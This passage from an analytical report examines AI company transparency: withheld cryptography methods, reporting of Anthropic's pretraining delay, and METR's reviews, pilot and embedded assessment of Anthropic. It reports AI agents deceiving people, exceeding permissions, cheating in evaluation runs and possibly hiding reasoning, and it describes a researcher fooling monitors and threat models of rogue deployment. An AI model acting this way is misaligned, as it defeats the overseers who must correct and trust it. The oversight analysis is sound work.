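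A low success rate matters less on tasks where a success is easy to recognise. Lean rejects bad proofs automatically, so a company can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Someone trying to break a cipher can do the same, because they need only one success. But a model that made a useful contribution once in a thousand attempts would be a poor research assistant if a person had to read every attempt to find it.

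This is also why people disagree about what the Riemann proof implies outside mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including improving AI. Williams thinks such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is compatible with both views. Outsiders would need results from the same model on messier work to decide between them, and they don't know which model it was.

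Readers also can't work out from a proof how much people contributed. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting, after which "Claude began to leave me in awe". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result that he built on, to 16 November. Torres summarises a report in Quanta that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. That is a large difference in what the models could do alone, but the public knows about it only because the people involved described how they worked. A checker would pass the proofs either way.

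A proof is even weaker evidence that a model is safe. A model could take reckless shortcuts on a company's servers while looking for a proof, as early versions of Claude Mythos Preview did on other tasks, and still produce the same Lean file.

### The case for withholding the cryptographic methods

OpenAI and Anthropic did not release the part of their cryptography results that outsiders could have checked. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company will publish its methods. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies also named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and withheld the exact dates of discovery.

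There are good reasons to keep the methods secret. A software maker can often fix an ordinary bug with an update, but these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the algorithms, which takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing a working method before then would help attackers while most potential victims could do little about it, and it might also expose messages intercepted and stored years ago.

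Secrecy will probably not last, though. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, although they don't say whether the weaknesses were the same. They also point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". If others can repeat the work, the best course is to warn people early and leave out the method. The companies did roughly that after notifying the US government.

Without knowing the algorithm, the public cannot judge how serious the problem is or test the companies' claim that there is no immediate public threat. A weakness might let an attacker read protected messages today, or it might make an attack somewhat easier but still far from practical. The Rupture Brief recounts that three US agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems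 protecting sensitive information. The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures, so its owners could not tell whether their holdings were at risk. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement and fell back the same afternoon.

The companies defend their testing by citing the cryptographic principle that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The public can rely on that principle only when people publish the attempts that succeed. Here a small group knows which systems failed, and everyone else has to replace all the older ones or risk using one that failed. The companies also seem to have less reason to hide the dates than the methods. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", and even approximate dates would let outsiders check that.

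### The exact wording of a training delay

When a company's statement is the only evidence, small changes in wording matter a great deal. The two companies wrote that *researchers* found the weaknesses while testing models. The Rupture Brief said in its headline that the *models* had found them. That may well be true, but the companies' sentence doesn't specify how much of the work the models did.

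A 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shows how quickly such details disappear. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" and placed the delay between November and January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The paragraph is about a model that did not yet exist, and in it Amodei does not promise to hold back models that had already been pretrained or to stop staff from using them.

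News reports shortened this in different ways:

- Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called it a "training delay", which could also cover the later stages of training.
- Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, wrote of the "latest" model where Amodei had written "next". ABC News ran the same story under the same headline.
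- Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) mentions pre-training in the text, but someone who saw only the headline could easily conclude that Anthropic had postponed a release.

StanislavKrym's own title uses "paused", which suggests that a run had already started, and omits "at least". The original is also imprecise about the length of the delay. It would be about six weeks if the start date moved from late November to early January, but thirteen if it moved from the beginning of November to the end of January.

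The reason for the delay also changed in the retelling. Ortutay reported that the delay was not due to "a specific security incident or concern". Amodei ruled out only an incident and "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". His main reasons for waiting included better security for the model's weights and better alignment. He also wrote that the next generation of models required a higher standard than Anthropic had met at the time, a significant admission about the company's safeguards that readers of the shorter versions could easily miss.

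Even a reader with the exact words cannot confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining in November, or that it will meet the new standard before it starts. Amodei proposed a partial remedy in the same essay. He wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" and assess safety practices independently, so that someone other than the company could check a statement like his.

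## METR's reviews of company risk claims and its four-company pilot

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). For a year before that, METR had mostly worked from documents. Anthropic wrote reports arguing that its models posed little danger, and METR read fuller versions than the public received, then published its opinion of the arguments. In early 2026, METR also tested the internal models of four companies itself.

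### How a document review works

A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much danger its models pose, including those that only its staff use. A system card can present test results without drawing a conclusion from them, but a risk report has to reach a conclusion and defend it. In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for duties it might later take on under its scaling policy. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

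The reports have since become longer and more revealing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. It includes notes on how it covers unreleased models, and its section on misalignment is mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". In his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights an episode in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

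METR's first three reviews followed roughly the same steps. Anthropic sent METR the report along with material the public would not see, including a critique by Anthropic's own staff. A small METR team read both and asked Anthropic questions in a shared chat channel. METR then drafted an opinion on each main claim, covering whether the evidence was clear, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. Anthropic revised its report in response, or promised to, and checked METR's text for confidential information before publication.

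The exchange improves the report but can hide its original faults, so in March and May 2026 METR published two opinions each time, one on the report it first received and one on the revised version. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first opinion.

METR also comments on what the company removed. It considers what kind of material was removed, whether the stated reasons are sound, whether the company's interests were reasonably balanced against the public's, and whether any of the material matters to METR's own disagreements. The March 2026 review covered five removed passages. METR thought that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them. Without a reviewer, readers can't tell whether a removed passage contains a trade secret or bad news.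 But METR assessed only the removed passages, not whether the report should have included other things that Anthropic told METR privately.

### Reports on a fixed schedule

A company could write a risk report for each release or publish one at regular intervals, such as every quarter. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so safety staff rush any work that must be finished before a launch, and they have less time for other things. Tying reports to releases also leaves out any model that stays inside the company. A scheduled report can cover every model in use on a given date, whether or not the company plans to release it.

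The main drawback is that a new model may go unexamined for months. If staff start using one the day after the cut-off date, outsiders have to judge it by the findings on its predecessor. This is reasonable while progress is gradual and the company's safeguards are strong enough for any model it is likely to train in the next six months or so. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the safeguards will no longer have that margin, and the reports will have to come more often.

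On 8 May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview widely for more than ten weeks, and METR noted that its conclusions did not apply to that model.

Requiring a report before each internal deployment would close the gap, but it would bring back the rush, and companies would strongly resist disclosing unannounced models. A compromise is to keep the schedule but require the next report to cover any model that the company has used internally for longer than a set period and that is well ahead of anything on sale. Lawmakers could let the company publish a few months late to protect its launch plans. This seems better than either the schedule alone or a report before every deployment, although someone would have to define "well ahead", and the company would know before outsiders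 did whether its model qualified.

### A wrong answer about training

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that the model had no surprising abilities METR didn't know about, and that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning.

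Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This matters because Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on reading that reasoning. A model that gets a lower score whenever it writes down a plan to cheat may stop writing down such plans but keep cheating. METR's main disagreement with the report was that METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of simple misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without putting any of it into words.

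A reviewer can therefore find a real error just by asking questions, in this case one that the company had apparently not noticed. METR was much less successful at checking the answers independently. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses, and Anthropic let it contact volunteers and other staff privately, but METR had done only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which Anthropic used to argue that the model was not dramatically more capable. A company that set out to deceive METR would probably have passed this review.

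### The survey of 16 employees

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was now uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model might recognise the tests as artificial, and it knew of bad behaviour that they had missed. While measuring time horizons, for instance, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models for cheating in identical ways.

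Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at covert sabotage than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the coding tool its staff use, from 10% to nearly 100%.

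METR's other big objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether Opus 4.6, with three months of work on its supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. But three had originally called this likely, and two had said it was already possible. They changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them to discuss their responses.

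Anthropic's February 2026 report used the same survey as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR obtained the questions and criticised them in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance", so estimates of 1% and 49% would have been recorded as the same answer. One heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers. METR's own randomised trials with software developers had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

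One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review and dropped it from the updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not rule out that Anthropic had pressured the respondents, though it had no particular reason to think so.

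METR also objected to the argument's logic. It said progress could speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR still believed the claim, mostly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the original report without such evidence. It had also said in March that weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident.

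This seriously limits how far anyone can rely on document reviews of unreleased models. The public record that METR needed to accept Anthropic's conclusion exists only because Anthropic sold the model. If Anthropic had written the same report but not released Opus 4.6, METR would have had to ask for much more information or withhold its agreement.

### Low risk because the models were limited

In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and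 alignment training.

That reason will not last, because it depends on the model being weak and so gets worse with each improvement, whereas good safeguards could keep working on a somewhat stronger model. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the same report, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

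The October review was also the one most visibly affected by material hidden from the public. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version persuaded the reviewers that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Knowing this is very useful to readers, but they can't judge how bad the examples are.

### Testing four companies' internal models

A document review starts from the claims a company chose to make. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, would rather have outside investigators choose the questions and produce new evidence themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

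In late 2025, METR announced a plan to regularly assess whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems (METR, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part in a pilot, and the law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on the agreements (Neal & Leroy, 2026). METR ran the pilot in February and March 2026 and published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how they used those models in their own work.

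METR mainly wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It tested the agents on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. According to METR, the agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills a rogue deployment would need most.

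To judge whether the agents would try, METR collected incidents from system cards, its own tests and private reports by the companies. It rated each incident by how far the agent had overstepped its instructions and how deceptive it had been. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks meant to measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

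METR then looked at whether the companies would catch an agent that tried. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and METR thinks that monitors reading such notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. This is fairly reassuring, but it assumes that models write out their reasoning honestly. For that, METR relied on its own experiments and on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

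METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". Its conclusion about the agents' limits therefore covered the models of early 2026, not the ones companies were using by the end of the year.

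The pilot was a clear advance on the document reviews for learning about unreleased models, because METR could try the models itself without waiting for public access. But the conditions were generous to the companies. A company could leave the pilot without public notice, and those with the most embarrassing results would have had the most reason to do so. METR also avoided comparing the companies with one another. In its summary, it described their monitoring systems as "of variable quality" but did not rank them. To its credit, METR acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies had shaped some of its choices, but outsiders cannot tell how the report would have read if METR had not needed the companies' cooperation again.

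### Companies that choose their own reviewers

Two proposals provide standards for judging these exercises. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that could withstand deception by the company. METR's document reviews belong near the bottom of that scale because they depended on honest answers. The pilot was stronger because METR ran its own tests, but it was a single exercise and still relied on the companies' word for some facts.

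The terms of the four document reviews also differed, and they did not steadily improve:

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, written answers, calls with staff, one structured interview | A check that METR understood to cover leaks only | No changes |
| March 2026 | Full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training |
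| May 2026 | Survey questions, monitoring results, material from the March review | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Redaction and a general veto | Minor changes after feedback, no redactions |

A veto is hard to reconcile with independence, even if nobody uses it. METR accepted it because the process was still a pilot, and said it wanted future checks to cover redactions only. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the March and May reviews that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked either review. The silent exit in the four-company pilot gave the public no such warning.

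The broader objection is that a company picks who reviews it, so it can choose someone friendly and stop inviting anyone who is too critical. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, according to its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. These rules deal with money, but METR depends more on access. It could evaluate models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without either company's help because anyone could use them, but it cannot do that with a model the developer has not released.

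METR said publicly that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequate, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. Anthropic's response doesn't show how other companies would react to criticism, and there is no such record for companies that never invite a reviewer.

Cotra's better reply is to publish as much of the evidence as possible so that other scientists can check the evaluators' work. A company would gain little from hiring a lenient reviewer if anyone could see that the conclusions didn't follow. She accepts that confidential information and limited staff time make full openness impossible. The critics quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* doubt that companies will limit what they hide. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a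 technical one". Cotra's remedy is also weakest for unreleased models, because companies often have the best reasons to keep the most important evidence about them secret.

Having someone other than the company choose the reviewer would answer the objection more directly. A regulator could appoint reviewers, or companies could pay into a common fund that assigns them. Anthropic and other developers have pledged to the White House to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but so far the companies still hire them.

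## METR inside Anthropic: wide access and a redacted report

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had tried to answer the same question for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, largely by asking its staff. METR could look at the company's records. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

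METR carried out an embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside a company with access close to an employee's. It began two months before Anthropic publicly announced that METR would have such access.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the work took roughly half a person-year. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, compared with only one structured interview for its first review of an Anthropic risk report a year earlier.

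Anthropic gave METR figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, and benchmark scores for internal models. METR also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys.

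Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful items was the date each model became available to most employees. Outsiders normally date a model by its release, which doesn't work for a model that is never released. With the internal dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so in this respect it had less access than most employees. METR had tested internal models directly in its four-company pilot earlier in the year, but here it relied on Anthropic's measurements and staff accounts. A dishonest company could still have misled METR, but making its training records, benchmark scores and fifteen people's accounts agree would have been much harder than giving a false answer in a chat channel.

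Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, according to Bot Mutiny. METR can vouch for redacted evidence because it saw that evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic can say what the dropped check would have found.

As usual, Anthropic did not pay METR. It supplied free tokens (units of model use), which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations and cannot accept any from employees of frontier developers. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Such conflicts will probably recur, since few people can do these assessments and the companies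 being assessed want to hire them.

### What "twice as fast" measures

Most of the team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was likely improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a gradable result. AP (2026) left out the restriction to such tasks when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

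The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Rate compared with the earlier period | Where the figure comes from | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 23 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval around that figure | 18 to 34 |
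| 1.1 to 2.9 | Other ways of analysing the scores | 13 to 35 |
| 1.4 | An analysis that includes models from all developers | 17 |
| 1.3 to 3 | Rates that would not have surprised METR, given all its evidence | 16 to 36 |

The confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is narrower than the real uncertainty. It accounts for errors in the estimated score of each model, but not for the possibility that METR included the wrong models in the calculation or that the scoring method is flawed.

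With different scoring methods, the result ranges from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. A composite score depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose a new model solves ten tasks that its predecessor could not. If those tasks are about equally hard, the new model may be only slightly better, but if they span a wide range of difficulty, it has improved a lot. Brinsa reports that METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

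The estimate of 1.4 also raises doubts about the headline figure. METR suggests it may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic's progress may also have been slow before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. In that case, next year's progress would continue at the old pace. Newer internal models, which people who follow only product launches could not have seen, made a lasting change in the rate look more plausible. They raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9.

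METR's evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly good, and "twice as fast" is a reasonable central guess, though the range is wide. It is much less clear what the speed-up means for work that is hard to grade. The best models also increasingly score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks that the tests barely distinguish them.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. A simple way to read this is to call the old rate 1 and the new rate 2. AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2, so without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR describes the 80% as a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

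METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The interviews were less conclusive. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

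AI was mostly helping people do research rather than doing it alone. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted. She works at METR but was not on the project and had not seen the unredacted report. She and others have therefore tried to work out from the outside whether the figure makes sense.

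Cotra notes that capabilities improve both because companies use more training compute and because they find better methods. Suppose each source used to supply half the growth. If growth in compute stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

Cotra next considers the search for better methods, which takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling that progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the increase at roughly tenfold. That is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls, though both numbers are uncertain. In April, Anthropic had argued that doubling progress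 would take about a fortyfold gain in staff productivity. If Cotra is even roughly right, that argument was far too reassuring.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reaches a different answer from a similar model:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

R&D compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more of it, because otherwise they will have more ideas than they can test. If labour and R&D compute both rise tenfold, progress also rises tenfold, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After allowing for such an increase in compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

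This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because compute for experiments is a separate quantity. The disagreement is partly about what to count. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, someone could fairly credit AI with the result. The rest of the disagreement depends on how much R&D compute Anthropic added, and Anthropic treats its compute figures as commercially sensitive.

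### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. That right follows the approach to transparency that METR published on 14 October. METR's summary of the terms mentions no veto over publication. Anthropic did have a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which came out two weeks earlier under older terms.

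METR used its right to disclose, writing that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much the company's methods had improved), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

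Mowshowitz infers that the benchmark analysis is only the part of the case METR could publish, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, though METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain. Publishing the evidence might not settle the question, but it would let other experts argue for a different interpretation, which they can't do now.

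| Conclusion | What a reader can check | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on benchmarks ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate | The trend among released models, using Epoch AI's public index | Scores of unreleased models and results on internal benchmarks |
| The change is lasting, and not a single jump | Very little, since public models also fit a jump | Scores and internal availability dates of unreleased models |
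| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Almost nothing | Anthropic's compute records and METR's reading of them |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Whether the figure fits simple models like Cotra's and Tadepalli's | Redacted evidence and METR's judgement |
| No obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year | Whether the general argument is plausible | The redacted analysis of bottlenecks |
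| Anthropic withheld important evidence | Anthropic's own confirmation that it removed information | METR's opinion of how important it was |

The conclusion about bottlenecks is probably the most worrying item in the table, because it concerns what happens next. Lorica considers the central finding significant despite the redactions, partly because of the lack of bottlenecks. Readers who disagree have no evidence to examine, and METR itself said that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

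Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa, citing AP, reports that McCandlish accepted the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had also seen a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August, so it could compare the two. The public version covers February to July 2026. It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction behind that rating than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products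 and systems. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

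The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But a reader could as easily have taken it to mean 1.3 as 1.97, and would not have known that Anthropic thought the figure might already be above two. It is hard to see what secret the vaguer wording protected, since Anthropic had the right to remove the 1.97 from METR's report in November but left it in.

A doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. According to Cotra's summary, the baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI has to be a plausible cause of the doubling. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company has already met it.

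Her reading is plausible, but METR measured the acceleration against the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. If Anthropic improved unusually slowly during part of that period, progress could be twice METR's baseline and still fall short of the policy's threshold.

METR's companion review of the August report, which found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold, covered the models as they stood on 15 July. Outsiders could not read it until 5 November, sixteen weeks later. Anthropic's staff had kept using AI to build the next models in the meantime, so the review probably described a stage of development that the company had already passed.

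### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September, only weeks before the redactions, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, however, that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the companies feared the release of trade secrets and worried that evaluators working inside one company could carry proprietary information to another.

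One of these people described two measures under discussion: having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely. But employees may be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague is watching, and under a rule against working at two companies, a project like METR's four-company pilot would need more specialists, who are scarce.

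Another of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information companies most want to protect can be the same information evaluators need to judge a model's risk. This was true of METR's assessment. The public could use details about how much faster Anthropic's methods are improving, and what might slow them down, to judge how close AI is to taking over AI research, but a competitor could use the same details to decide where to invest.

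On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic said it would give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. It said it could not publish everything itself because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. METR would publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

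Anthropic also said that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR says it uses significant amounts of free tokens from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering, which is in tension with this standard. Paying for the tokens out of donations would make METR more independent but leave it with less money for staff.

If Amodei's promise covered only conclusions, Anthropic kept it. METR published an uncomfortable finding, criticised the redactions and explained how they weakened its report. Anthropic did much worse against its own statement of 15 October, because readers got the conclusions without most of the evidence. METR has also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

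Anthropic's main reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If rapid acceleration is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would increase the danger, and a company could sincerely believe this while also benefiting from the secrecy. The weakness is that Anthropic alone decided which details were too dangerous to publish. An independent person with access to both the full and redacted reports could rule on disputed passages, as a judge can inspect confidential documents before deciding what the other side may see.

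### The House of Commons asks for the full report

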